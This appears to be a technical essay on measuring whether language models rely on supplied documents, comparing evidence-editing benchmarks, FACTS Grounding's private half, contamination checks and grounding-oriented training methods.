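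To find the passage to rewrite, R1 answers a paraphrase of the question and writes out its reasoning. A search program combines the question, reasoning and answer into one query and retrieves the most similar parts of the documents. If R1 can answer from those parts alone, they become the critical passage; otherwise, the search starts again.

A model then writes several false versions of that passage. The program chooses between them using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Each version's score is

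perplexity of the question alone − perplexity of the question after the rewritten passage.

Suppose the question has a perplexity of 40 alone, 25 after version A and 32 after version B. The scores are 15 and 8, so the program keeps A.

The score measures how much a passage helps the model predict the *question*. Fang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts what the model knows, but a passage that repeats the question's wording could score well while contradicting very little. They also report no human check that the rewritten passages support the new answers.

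The table gives the share of exactly correct answers before and after the rewriting.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% → 45% | 72% → 55% | 51% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% → 42% | 72% → 53% | 57% → 41% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% → 41% | 83% → 53% | 35% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% → 41% | 49% → 45% | 23% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 48% | 53% → 59% | 29% → 32% |

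All 11 models scored lower on the new HotpotQA, and Fang and colleagues see this as a sign that the old scores were inflated. Exact matching can't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish between answers from memory, misreadings, and sensible replies to a broken passage. Removing memorized answers doesn't easily explain the gains on MuSiQue, where the rewriting may have made some questions easier.

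A comparison on HotpotQA helps separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of rewriting. The researchers had a model choose a random new answer and rewrite the evidence to match. Averaged over ten models, accuracy fell from 60% to 45% with the random rewrite and to 41% with the selected one. Random rewriting, which involves no search for a strong contradiction, therefore produced about three quarters of the full drop.

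### Facts that really changed

In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) took their new answers from real events. Their dataset, WikiRecentChanges, draws on Wikidata, a public database that records facts such as which team an athlete plays for. From a copy dated December 3, 2025, they selected facts that had a date in 2025 and belonged to 27 kinds that can change. Selecting by date avoided old facts that editors had only just added or corrected, which a simpler comparison of two copies of the database would have included.

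This gave just under 2,400 updated facts, and they added about as many stable ones, such as birthplaces. For each fact, Qwen3 14B then wrote a passage of a few sentences based on the subject's Wikipedia page, and a false passage with a plausible wrong answer. For the baseball player Juan Soto, the true passage says he plays for the New York Mets, and a false one says he plays for the San Diego Padres.

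A program can repeat this process with a newer copy of the database. The result is also closer to a common use of retrieval, supplying facts newer than the model. The table shows replies to questions about updated facts, as shares of all replies.

| Model | Correct with no passage | Correct with the true passage | Closed-book answer repeated despite the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 5.5% | 83.2% | 8.5% |
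| Qwen3 8B | 7.8% | 80.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 77.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.5% | 63.7% | 19.1% |

The prompt told the models to judge whether to trust the passage, so these are not ordinary follow rates. Giving GPT-OSS 20B the current date and its training cutoff raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 63.8%. Asking it to consider whether the answer could have changed raised accuracy to 71.6%.

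On questions about stable facts, Wallat and colleagues wanted the models to reject the false passage, but the eight models gave the false answer to between 58% and 95% of these questions. The same replies would count as successes on NQ-Swap, so a tester who reuses these items has to decide whether the model should follow the passage or judge whether it is true.

Some updates leave the older fact true. For example, 441 of the updated items ask which award a person received, and an award from 2019 is still a correct answer after the person wins another in 2025. Questions work better if they ask about facts with only one current value, such as the head of an organization, or if they state the year.

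### What developers can still predict

All three methods are public, so a developer can prepare for the next version before it exists.

| Test | Known in advance | New in each version |
|---|---|---|
| *MemoReason* | The surrounding text, the questions and the formula for each answer | Names, dates and numbers |
| LastingBench | The questions, most of the documents and the original answers | The critical passages and their answers |
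| WikiRecentChanges | The database, the kinds of fact and the wording of the questions | The people, organizations and events |

New values do little to protect the test if a developer trains on the templates. In the Velanthor example, a model could learn to subtract the first date from the second whenever that text appears, which would work for any pair of years. Preventing this requires new questions or texts, which bring back most of the human work.

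Another weakness is that only four of the 12 questions about each text have answers that change between versions. Four others have the same answer in every version, and for the remaining four the correct answer is always that the text does not determine the answer. A system that had memorized the public answers could therefore score 67% on a new version without reading it. The main ranking in *MemoReason* uses all 12 questions, so a tester who is worried that a system was trained on the test should report a separate score for the four questions whose answers change.

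With LastingBench, knowing the original answer can help the developer in a different way, because that answer is wrong wherever the rewrite succeeded. On a yes-or-no question, the new answer must be the opposite of the old one. On other questions, a system could learn to avoid its closed-book answer, much as FIDES does on NQ-Swap.

Fang and colleagues argue that the revised passages are also harder to memorize. They fine-tuned four models on the old and new versions of 2WikiMultihopQA, and the training error stayed higher on the new version. This suggests that the revised set is harder to learn, but they did not test how well the fine-tuned models could answer its questions. A developer could also train for longer.

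WikiRecentChanges protects best against memorization, provided the model's training ended before the events. Even then, some answers are public early. Soto's move to the Mets, for example, was public in December 2024, before his first season there in 2025. Wallat and colleagues suggest that such announcements, along with lucky guesses, explain the closed-book scores of 4% to 12% on updated facts.

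This protection expires even if the test never leaks. A model trained on news from 2025 can learn the new answers, and then it has no outdated memory for the passage to correct. One of the eight models in the study, Phi-4-mini, already had a training cutoff of March 2025. The tester therefore needs to rebuild the set shortly before each evaluation and compare the date of every fact with the model's cutoff.

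### Invented names and real ones

A model already has associations with a real replacement name, and these can make the edited passage implausible. When Longpre and colleagues edited a passage to say that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a model had reasons to doubt it besides remembering that the country was Germany. An invented name such as Velanthor avoids this problem. A correct answer about Velanthor must come from the passage, unless the question has few possible answers or its answer stays the same between versions.

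A fully invented passage may be easy to recognize as a test. The instructions for generating names in *MemoReason* specify that they should be plausible but look "clearly invented". A developer could train a system to follow its documents closely when it sees such names, and the system might not do the same with passages about real places such as France. Running some variants with the names of real but obscure people and places would help check for this.

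The invented names can also clash with the sentence around them. The Velanthor passage describes the Sovereign Pact Stability Council as a semi-presidential system, which would suit a republic but not a council. Rules about numbers do not catch this sort of mistake.

Plausibility is a bigger problem for LastingBench, whose own example replaces Dubai with Mars. A model that rejects such a passage may have interpreted it correctly, and the T5 models in the NQ-Swap study also resisted nonsensical replacements.

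The updated facts in WikiRecentChanges are the most natural because they are true. The passages are less natural because a model wrote them all in the same short, tidy form. Wallat and colleagues did this so that the true and false passages would match in style, and their average perplexities were close, at 20.7 and 22.9.

The authors read 50 passages of each kind, and every one supported the intended answer. With no failures in 50, up to about 6% of all the passages could still be faulty. The check also did not cover the rest of the story. One false passage, written from December 2025 data, describes a football club's run to the league title in the 2025–26 season, which still had months to go.

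For a test of whether a passage overrides memory, real changes are still the better choice, or real names with new values.

### Checking that two versions are equally hard

If a system scores 92% on the old version of a test and 81% on the new one, it may have been trained on the old version, or the new version may be harder. None of the three methods rules out a difference in difficulty. A template keeps the text and the formula the same, but changing the numbers can change the difficulty, since 2000 − 1990 is easier than 1949 − 1938. A rewritten passage can state the answer more clearly than the original, or less clearly.

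In WikiRecentChanges, the mix of facts can also change between editions. Sports teams account for 36% of the updated facts in the 2025 edition, and a year with many elections would bring more political offices. Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of questions about teams and 60% of those about awards. It would score 75% on a set with 60% teams and 40% awards, but 70% if the proportions were reversed. Reporting each kind of fact separately, or giving each a fixed weight, removes the differences in score that come from the mix.

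A tester can estimate the rest with *reference models*, whose training must have ended before the older version became public, so that they cannot have trained on either version. Open-weight models work well because the tester can store a copy that never changes, whereas a company may update or withdraw a commercial model. The GPT-OSS models, whose training data ends in June 2024, would qualify for two editions of WikiRecentChanges built from the events of 2025 and 2026.

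The tester runs the reference models and the new system on both versions, with the same prompt and scorer:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, average | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| System under test | 92% | 81% | −11 points |

The reference models' scores suggest that the new version is 4 points harder. Training on the old version is one possible cause of the remaining 7 points of the system's drop. ConStat, which Fang and colleagues cite, also tests for contamination by comparing a model's performance on a test with its performance on a reference test.

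The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points. The extra difficulty could instead multiply every model's error rate by the same factor. The reference models' error rate rose from 20% to 24%, a factor of 1.2. The same factor would raise the system's error rate from 8% to 9.6%, leaving 9.4 points of its drop unexplained. The two assumptions give closer results when the reference models score close to the system on the old version, but such models may be hard to find when the system is much newer.

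One reference model is not enough to adjust scores for a difference in difficulty between versions of a test. The random and selected rewrites of HotpotQA are in effect two new versions of the same test, and none of the ten models could have trained on either. The models scored 5 points lower on the selected version on average, but individual results varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points higher on it, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 13 points lower. A tester who used only the 8B model would have adjusted the scores in the wrong direction.

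Similar averages don't prove equal difficulty either. If each version has 400 separately drawn questions and a reference model answers 80% correctly, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2.8 percentage points.

Even if the two scores are identical, the methods used to make the versions could differ in difficulty by about 5.5 points in either direction. It is therefore better to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and check that the whole margin of error falls within it. Using the same templates in both versions usually narrows the margin, but the margin has to be calculated by resampling whole texts, because questions about the same text share its names and rules.

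*MemoReason* already has suitable data for such a check. Its nine models answered ten variants of every question, so the researchers could group the first variants of all the texts into one set, the second variants into another, and so on, and compare the average scores. They report only the average over all ten. If the ten sets were equally hard, that would be good evidence that an eleventh would be too.

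Reference models can't show how much of the drop in scores from real to invented texts is due to memory, because any model good enough to take the test was probably trained on text about the Apollo program. People who know little about the subject could take the test instead. If they also made more mistakes on the invented texts, part of the models' drop would probably be due to the new versions being harder.

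## Keeping half the test private: FACTS Grounding

Developers can start preparing for a new version of a test as soon as its owner publishes it. An owner can instead publish only part of the test and run the rest privately. Google did this in December 2024 with FACTS Grounding, which measures how well a model's answers keep to a document. It published 860 of the 1,719 examples and kept the rest private.

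Each example in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a document from the web, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. Hired raters wrote the requests, one of which asks for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancy in older mothers. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the longest has 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that needed mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so most failures should come from how the model handled the document. They assigned examples to the two halves by balanced random sampling, which should make the halves about equally hard.

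### Two stages of judging

Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first decide whether a reply addresses the request. Without this stage, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if a user asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, the model could reply that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. A report on wind power would support that reply, but the reply would be useless to the user. A reply is disqualified only if all three judges reject it. This stage lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

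Each judge then decides whether the document supports the reply. A reply fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The final score is the share of replies that pass, averaged over the judges.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions of the judges' prompts against human labels on 402 replies. They chose among them by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing supported and unsupported replies. Even with the chosen prompts, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the replies that people had labeled unsupported.

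### Version 2 and its scores

In December 2025, Google made FACTS Grounding one of four tests in a larger suite. The other three cover questions answered from memory, from web search and from images. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, owns the private sets, tests the models and hosts the results.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the original examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They checked the new judges against human ratings of 320 replies. On these replies, the old judges had a macro-F1 of 53 to 60 with the original prompt, and each new judge had 65 with a revised prompt.

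The table gives the four highest grounding scores that Cheng and colleagues report, along with Anthropic's best. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

On March 25, 2026, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the leader with 76.17%. This score is not comparable with those from version 1, where the best model had 83.6%, because the judges changed.

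### Support without dependence

FACTS Grounding tests whether a document supports an answer. It does not edit the evidence, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the document. One published request is to list the famous economists mentioned in a document about economic systems. If the document names Adam Smith and Karl Marx, a model could guess both without reading it, and the judges would pass the reply.

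Jacovi and colleagues say that a model should avoid using what it learned in training, but the judges see only the request, the document and the reply. The documents came from the web, so they may also be in the models' training data. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the requests are new and all leading models have trained on web text. This is a reasonable defense of the ranking, but it doesn't justify using the scores to measure how much a model depends on the document.

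A private half would be just as useful in an evidence-editing test, and the scores from FACTS Grounding show how to interpret one.

### Comparing the two halves

If a developer trains a system on the published examples, its score should rise more on the public half than on the private one. Some difference will also arise by chance. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the gap between the halves has a standard error of

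√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 860) = 1.9 percentage points.

About 95% of chance gaps will be smaller than twice that, so a gap under about 4 points is within the noise.

Jacovi and colleagues reported the two halves separately for each judge. The table shows their final scores averaged over the three judges, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | Public half | Private half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
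| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 82.9% | 84.3% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3% | 82.5% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9% | 79.2% | +1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 76.9% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 79.4% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.5% | 70.9% | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 71.7% | −1.4 |
| o1-mini | 60.9% | 63.1% | −2.2 |
| o1-preview | 61.1% | 62.2% | −1.1 |

The average gap is only 0.8 points, so the halves were about equally hard overall. But both Claude models did noticeably better on the public half. Training on it can't be the reason, because Google published the examples on the same day as these scores.

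Most of Sonnet's gap came from the first stage of judging, which disqualifies responses. Before disqualifications, its scores on the two halves differed by 1.5 points. Disqualifications then lowered its score by 1.0 point on the public half and 4.5 on the private half. Haiku's gap was 6.0 points before disqualifications. Its final gap is more than three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, even among nine models. The cause of Haiku's gap is unclear.

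A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof that the model was trained on the test. The tester should compare it with the gaps of reference models, ideally including older ones from the same developer. If a new Claude model had a gap of 6 points, Haiku's result would make contamination a less convincing explanation.

A small gap between the public and private scores doesn't rule out training on the test examples either. The two halves have the same kinds of documents and requests, so a developer who used the 860 public examples to teach a model the general style of answer might raise both scores equally. A developer with access to both halves could also raise both.

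Errors by the judges make a gap harder to see. On the 320 replies used to check version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the supported replies and 51% of the unsupported ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 73% and 32%. Suppose a model's replies are really supported 10 points more often on the public half. If the judges err at the same rates on its replies, the measured gap will be only

10 × (0.83 − 0.51) = 3.2 points with Gemini, and 10 × (0.73 − 0.32) = 4.1 with GPT-5.

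Averaged over the two judges, a real gap of 10 points would shrink to less than 4, which is within the noise.

### What the average hides

The published score does not show the gap between the public and private halves, because the leaderboard averages them (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Grounding*, 2024). Cheng and colleagues give only this average for version 2. A system that scores 90% on the public half and 80% on the private half gets the same 85% as one that scores 85% on both.

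Training on the public half can also raise the published average. If a developer raises its model's score on the public half by 10 points that way, the average rises by 5 even if the private score stays the same. In the December 2025 results, 5 points would have lifted the fourth-placed model almost level with the first.

Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, avoids this by ranking models on the private part alone. The same pool of annotators produced both parts by the same procedure, so the owners can still use the public score to look for overfitting.

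An outsider can sometimes recover the missing number. The halves of FACTS Grounding are almost the same size, so

private score = 2 × published average − public score.

Suppose a model's published average over the public and private halves is 74%, and an outsider runs it on the public examples and gets 78%. Its private score should then be about 70%, a gap of 8 points. The outsider has to use the same judges and settings, and any error in their public score is doubled in the gap. If the correct public score was 77%, the gap is only 6 points.

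It may be unclear which examples a score covers. In December 2025, the score for Claude 4.5 Opus had a margin of error of 3.3 points, while models with similar scores had margins of 2.3. A score of 62% would have a margin of about 3.2 points on 860 examples and 2.3 on all 1,719, so the Opus score may come from only one of the halves, but readers can't tell which one from the average.

### Choosing a system by its private score

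A private half does not prevent the inflation that comes from choosing the best of many versions, and The Decoder reports that developers can submit models directly to Kaggle. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a system, each with a true score of 80%. On 859 examples, the standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 859) = 1.4 percentage points.

If the versions' errors are independent, the highest-scoring of the 50 versions will exceed its true score by about 2.25 standard errors on average, or 3.1 points. The developer will probably release that version and report a score of about 83%.

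| Versions submitted | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |

If the versions fail on many of the same examples, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large, or about 1.5 points for 50 versions. That would still exceed the 0.9 points that separated second place from fourth on this leaderboard in December 2025.

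Limiting submissions is the simplest remedy, but the table shows that cutting the limit from 50 to 10 removes only a third of the excess. Using four times as many private examples would halve it. A limit also has to cover all of a developer's models together, including unreleased versions, or a company could test many private variants, as Meta did with 27 on Chatbot Arena.

### Giving back less information

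Research on adaptive data analysis, in which people choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results, offers ways to reveal less with each submission. One is the *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. Its original form compares an analyst's result on training data with the result on held-out data. On a test like FACTS Grounding, the public half could serve as the training data.

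The owner would run each submission on both halves and set a tolerance of, say, 4 points for the gap between the two scores. If a system scores 82% on the public half and 80% on the private half, the developer receives only the 82%, which it could have calculated itself. If the private score is 74%, the developer receives that score with a little random noise added. The owner would also add noise to the tolerance, and stop reporting scores after a fixed number of submissions whose gap exceeds it.

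This would warn a developer about overfitting while revealing little else about the private examples. It is less suitable for ranking systems, because two with the same public score could look identical even if their private scores differed by several points.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder* for leaderboards in 2015. The owner shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set step. If the best score is 80% and the step is 2 points, the owner would show a score of 83% but not one of 81.5%. The developer therefore can't use small, lucky improvements to guide the next version.

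With a step of 2 points, the best of 50 equally good versions would often still pass as an improvement, because on average it scores 3 points too high by chance. A step of 4 points would usually prevent this, but would also hide most real improvements. The Ladder works better on large private sets, where chance differences are smaller and the step can therefore be smaller.

Rounding scores is a cruder version of the same idea. In version 2, one changed verdict by one judge moves the average by 1 / (2 × 1,719), or 0.03 percentage points. A score such as 76.17% is precise enough to show that change. But its margin of error is about 2 points, so rounding to the nearest whole point would lose very little useful information.

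These methods slow the leak but don't stop it, so private examples still need to be retired eventually. A test's owner could publish and replace them after a set number of submissions, which would also let outsiders look for faulty items. Google has not yet done this with FACTS Grounding. Version 2 has new judges but the same private half. Replacing that half would take considerable work because people wrote the requests and checked every example by hand. Templates like those in *MemoReason* would make new examples easier to produce, but only for short answers that a program can calculate.

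### Who sees the private examples

When Kaggle tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the document, the request and the instruction. It does not receive an answer key, but for a grounding test its staff could write a good answer just by reading the document.

Judging can also expose the private examples to other companies. The judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues published contain the request, the document and the reply being judged. Version 2 uses GPT-5 as a judge. If Kaggle runs GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI receives the private examples and the tested model's replies, even when that model comes from another company, and OpenAI's servers produce GPT-5's verdicts.

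Whether OpenAI or any other provider trains on the examples depends on its contract with the tester, how long it keeps the data and whether its staff follow the rules. A leaderboard can't show any of this. A cautious tester would ask for a contract that forbids storage and training, and record which companies have received each example. Testers can also run models with downloadable weights, including judges, on their own computers.

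A tester can also keep a reserve of examples that no outside server has received and use it only for the final comparison. For models that run on a provider's servers, each reserve gives only one clean comparison.

### When a developer writes the test

Google wrote FACTS Grounding, owns Kaggle, supplies one of the judges and competes on the leaderboard. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises this conflict of interest as an objection to the whole suite, which a Google model led at launch. It also credits Google with documenting its methods, keeping a private set and accepting models from other companies.

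Judge bias is the easiest part of the problem to check. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges scored their own models' replies 3.23% higher on average. But a Gemini model came first under each of the three judges in version 1, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so bias in the Gemini judge can't explain Google's lead. Google's newest models also haven't always done best. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower on grounding than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by March 2026 an OpenAI model was in the lead.

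The choice of examples is harder to assess. In the suite's search test, Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This probably made the test harder for Gemini than for models with different knowledge. But a company could unintentionally favor its own model, for example by choosing the kinds of documents it already trains on.

Kaggle's role does not fully separate Google's developers from the private half. Google researchers checked all the examples before the launch in 2024, and Kaggle employees co-wrote both technical reports. There is no evidence that Google has trained a model on the private examples. But outsiders can't rule this out from the scores, because a model trained on both halves would show no gap between its public and private scores.

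The test would be more convincing if an independent organization owned the private set, especially if it also commissioned the examples. The owner could publish a cryptographic hash of the set at the start, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the owner later retired and published the examples, anyone could recalculate the hash to check that they were unchanged. The hash would not show who had seen them in the meantime.

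### Splitting an evidence-editing test

FACTS Grounding has one document per example, so random assignment works well. An evidence-editing test has several variants of each question, which random assignment could split between the two halves. If the Ostby ferry stopped in 1981 in the public version of a passage and in 1986 in the private version, a developer who trains on the public one has also seen the question and most of the passage in the private one. The tester should therefore assign each passage, along with every question and edit based on it, to a single half.

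The gap between public and private scores is a useful measure of overfitting only if both halves have the same mix of edit types. If the private half had more deletions, which many models handle badly, those models would appear to have overfitted to the public half even if they hadn't. A tester who wants to keep one edit type secret can include it only in the private half, but should report its scores separately and leave them out of the gap.

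Sending a provider several variants of a passage also reveals more than sending one. A company that receives the same passage with two different years can compare the copies and find the target claim. Sending only one variant of each passage would prevent this, but the tester could then no longer compare a model's answers to the same question before and after the edit. For commercial models, it is better to send all the variants in a single final evaluation and then treat those passages as known to the provider.

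## Systems trained on edited evidence

A private test set keeps its items out of training, but a developer can still make and train on thousands of other edited passages. If the training passages and the private test both contain only changed years, a high score can't show whether the model has learned to take its answers from the documents or only to copy a year when the question asks for a date.

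### An agent that never trained on edits

Meng and colleagues trained their search agent without edited documents, which makes it a useful comparison. The agent is based on Qwen2.5 7B and can search the passages supplied with a question, read one, check a claim against the text, or give a final answer with a list of supporting passages. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. Each attempt at a question earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the list contains exactly the supporting passages, and 0 otherwise.

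That reward doesn't show which of the agent's steps mattered. The training method, PCCC-RL, therefore replays some of the decisions. It restores the state just before a decision and continues from there twice, once with the agent's action and once with an alternative. The credit for the decision is the first reward minus the second. If reading a company history leads to a reward of 1, and running another search instead leads to 0, the decision to read gets a credit of 1.

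Replaying every decision would be expensive, so the method replays a random sample and predicts the rest:

credit = *d* + (*S* / *q*) × (*D* − *d*).

Here *d* is the predicted difference in reward, *D* is the difference found by replaying the decision, and *q* is the chance that the method replays it. *S* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose *d* is 0.2, *D* is 1 and *q* is 0.25. The credit is 0.2 without a replay and 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 with one. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which is the true difference even though the prediction was poor.

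The replays change only the agent's actions, and edited documents appear only in the test. If an edit preserves the meaning, the agent has to keep its supported answer. If an edit changes a fact, the answer and the citation both have to match the new fact. If an edit deletes the evidence, the agent has to find another supported route to the answer or decline. The table shows the share of correct replies on 300 edited pairs of each type, averaged over eight training runs. "Outcome only" is an agent trained on the final reward with the same budget of generated text, and C3 is another method that replays decisions.

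| Edit | Outcome only | C3 | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 85.6% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Irrelevant insertion | 91.0% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Evidence deleted | 63.5% | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| Relation changed | 58.8% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Scope changed | 50.6% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| Value changed | 61.0% | 66.4% | 71.0% |

PCCC-RL beat outcome-only training by 10 to 12 points on all four edits that change the meaning or remove the support. The agent had practised none of these edits, so practice with one kind of edit can't explain the gain. It also did better on unedited documents, giving the right answer with the right support for 56.7% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 51.8% for outcome-only training. C3 achieved most of the same improvement on edits, so the benefit probably comes from replaying decisions rather than from the details of PCCC-RL.

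The agent did worst when the edit changed the scope of a statement. In the six-sensor example, "none passed" became "not all of them passed". The expected reply is that at least one sensor failed, but that the passage doesn't show whether any passed. A comparison agent still answered that none had passed, while the PCCC-RL agent replied that some had.

That mistake is understandable, since people who say "not all of them passed" usually mean that some did. Rewriting the sentence as "at least one of the six sensors failed" would make the item fairer. The scorer should also compare the answer with the expected one, because a scorer that checked only whether the answer had changed would have passed this reply.

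A model learns less from replays when the evidence is redundant. If a second passage supports the same answer, skipping the first does no harm, so the decision to read it gets no credit. Meng and colleagues compared PCCC-RL with a method that had the same access to replays but used them differently. On HotpotQA, PCCC-RL led by 5.05 points on questions with one route to the answer and by 2.80 on the others. On MuSiQue, the leads were 4.35 and 1.74.

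The training signal also depends on the program that checks the agent's work. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the program's labels during training, the agent gave the right answer and support for 30.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 36.8% and almost level with the comparison method's 30.1%. Training on edited passages carries a similar risk, because human checkers found faults in about 12% of the edits they reviewed for Zhou and colleagues.

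### Training with ordinary documents

Even a small change to ordinary training can make a model follow edited passages more often. Standard instruction tuning trains a model on questions and answers without any documents, so the model has to recall the facts. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes a method, CINGS, that puts a relevant passage before each answer. The training error covers only the words of the answer:

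error = −Σ log P(word | question, passage, earlier words).

The model therefore gains nothing by learning to reproduce the passage. The training set has about 29,000 examples, and its passages are ordinary supporting text rather than text edited to contradict the model's memory. The table compares standard tuning with CINGS on a conflict version of Natural Questions and gives each model's largest loss on the ten other reading tests.

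| Model | Conflict questions | Largest loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% → 75.1% | T-REx, 69.8% → 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% → 72.3% | Natural Questions, 48.0% → 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% → 71.0% | HotpotQA, 60.0% → 54.2% |

The average over all 11 tests rose by 5.5 points, so the losses were exceptions. But the paper reports that the models gradually lost prior knowledge, and it suggests switching to a conventionally tuned model when no passage is available. This loss makes the result on conflict questions harder to interpret, because a model with less prior knowledge may follow the passage more often even if its reading comprehension hasn't improved.

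Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, provide a probe that helps separate these explanations. They trained models called QueryLM from scratch on web text with search queries and search results inserted into it. They then took 1,000 facts from the training documents and measured

log P(original value) − log P(edited value)

with passages supporting one value or the other. One edited passage, for example, gives Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. QueryLM did worse than comparable models without any passage, so its memory does seem to have been weaker. However, a weaker memory should also have made it less sure of the true value when the passage supported that value. Instead, both kinds of passage moved QueryLM's preference more strongly than the baseline's, which suggests that it had learned to use the passages.

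A model can still learn something that applies to only one kind of evidence. Ponkshe and colleagues trained another version of the model with "oracle" search results, which were summaries of the training document and always contained the needed fact. The table shows perplexity on unseen documents. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

| Training results | No search results | Prepared results | Live search results |
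|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.96 | 7.44 | 7.78 |
| Oracle | 10.17 | 5.03 | 10.07 |

The oracle version depended heavily on the prepared results but got almost no help from live ones. It also answered fewer questions with search, 9.7% compared with 12.2% on single-fact questions. A test that used only prepared results would have made it look like the better-grounded model.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how a system responds to edits. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn documents into a database of facts and answer questions from it. The model averaged 46.6% on four ordinary question sets, slightly below the 49.0% of Search-R1, which searches the text directly. But it did much better than Search-R1 after the researchers replaced facts with false ones, even though its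 training questions came from unedited HotpotQA.

### Learning to override everything

Training a model directly on false statements can teach it to use them even when they are irrelevant to the question. In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied questions such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside one learned fact, that Paris is in France, and still use another, that the tower is in Paris.

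They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples and tested it on yes-or-no questions about causes. The approximate accuracies below compare the fine-tuned model with the original one prompted to reason step by step. Guessing would score 50%.

| Premise in the prompt | Step-by-step prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Adds a new fact | 80% | 85% |
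| Contradicts what the model knows | 50% | 75% |
| Is irrelevant | 75% | 90% |

For GPT-4o, the training helped in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy when the premise was irrelevant.

A controlled experiment by Yamin and colleagues suggests why. They trained a small model on an invented network of facts until it could combine two of them with over 99% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on questions with a false premise. The premise changed the first fact in a third of the examples, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the remaining third. Accuracy rose quickly on the questions where the premise mattered but stayed poor on those where it didn't. The model had apparently learned to override its memory every time, which gives the right answer for two thirds of the training examples.

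The new prompt format was not the cause, since the model learned to ignore irrelevant premises almost perfectly when the researchers fine-tuned it only on those. The hard part was learning *when* to override. Mixing false premises into the original training produced a model that handled both cases but learned ordinary facts more slowly.

The fine-tuned toy model would score very well on an evidence-editing test that contained only relevant changes. Tests therefore need items where following the document is a mistake. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower in Paris opened, and the only passage describes the half-size copy in Las Vegas, which opened in 1999. A model that has learned to give whatever year it finds will answer 1999.

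### Leaving out a type of edit

A researcher can test whether training on edits has a general effect by leaving one type of edit out of the training set. For example, the set might contain replacements, contradictions and paraphrases but no deletions. The researcher then tests the model on new replacements, on deletions, and on cases like the Las Vegas one, and compares each result with that of the same model before this training.

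| New replacements | Deletions (left out) | Following is wrong | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | No worse | The model relies on evidence more generally |
| Better | No change | No worse | It has learned the kinds of edit it practised |
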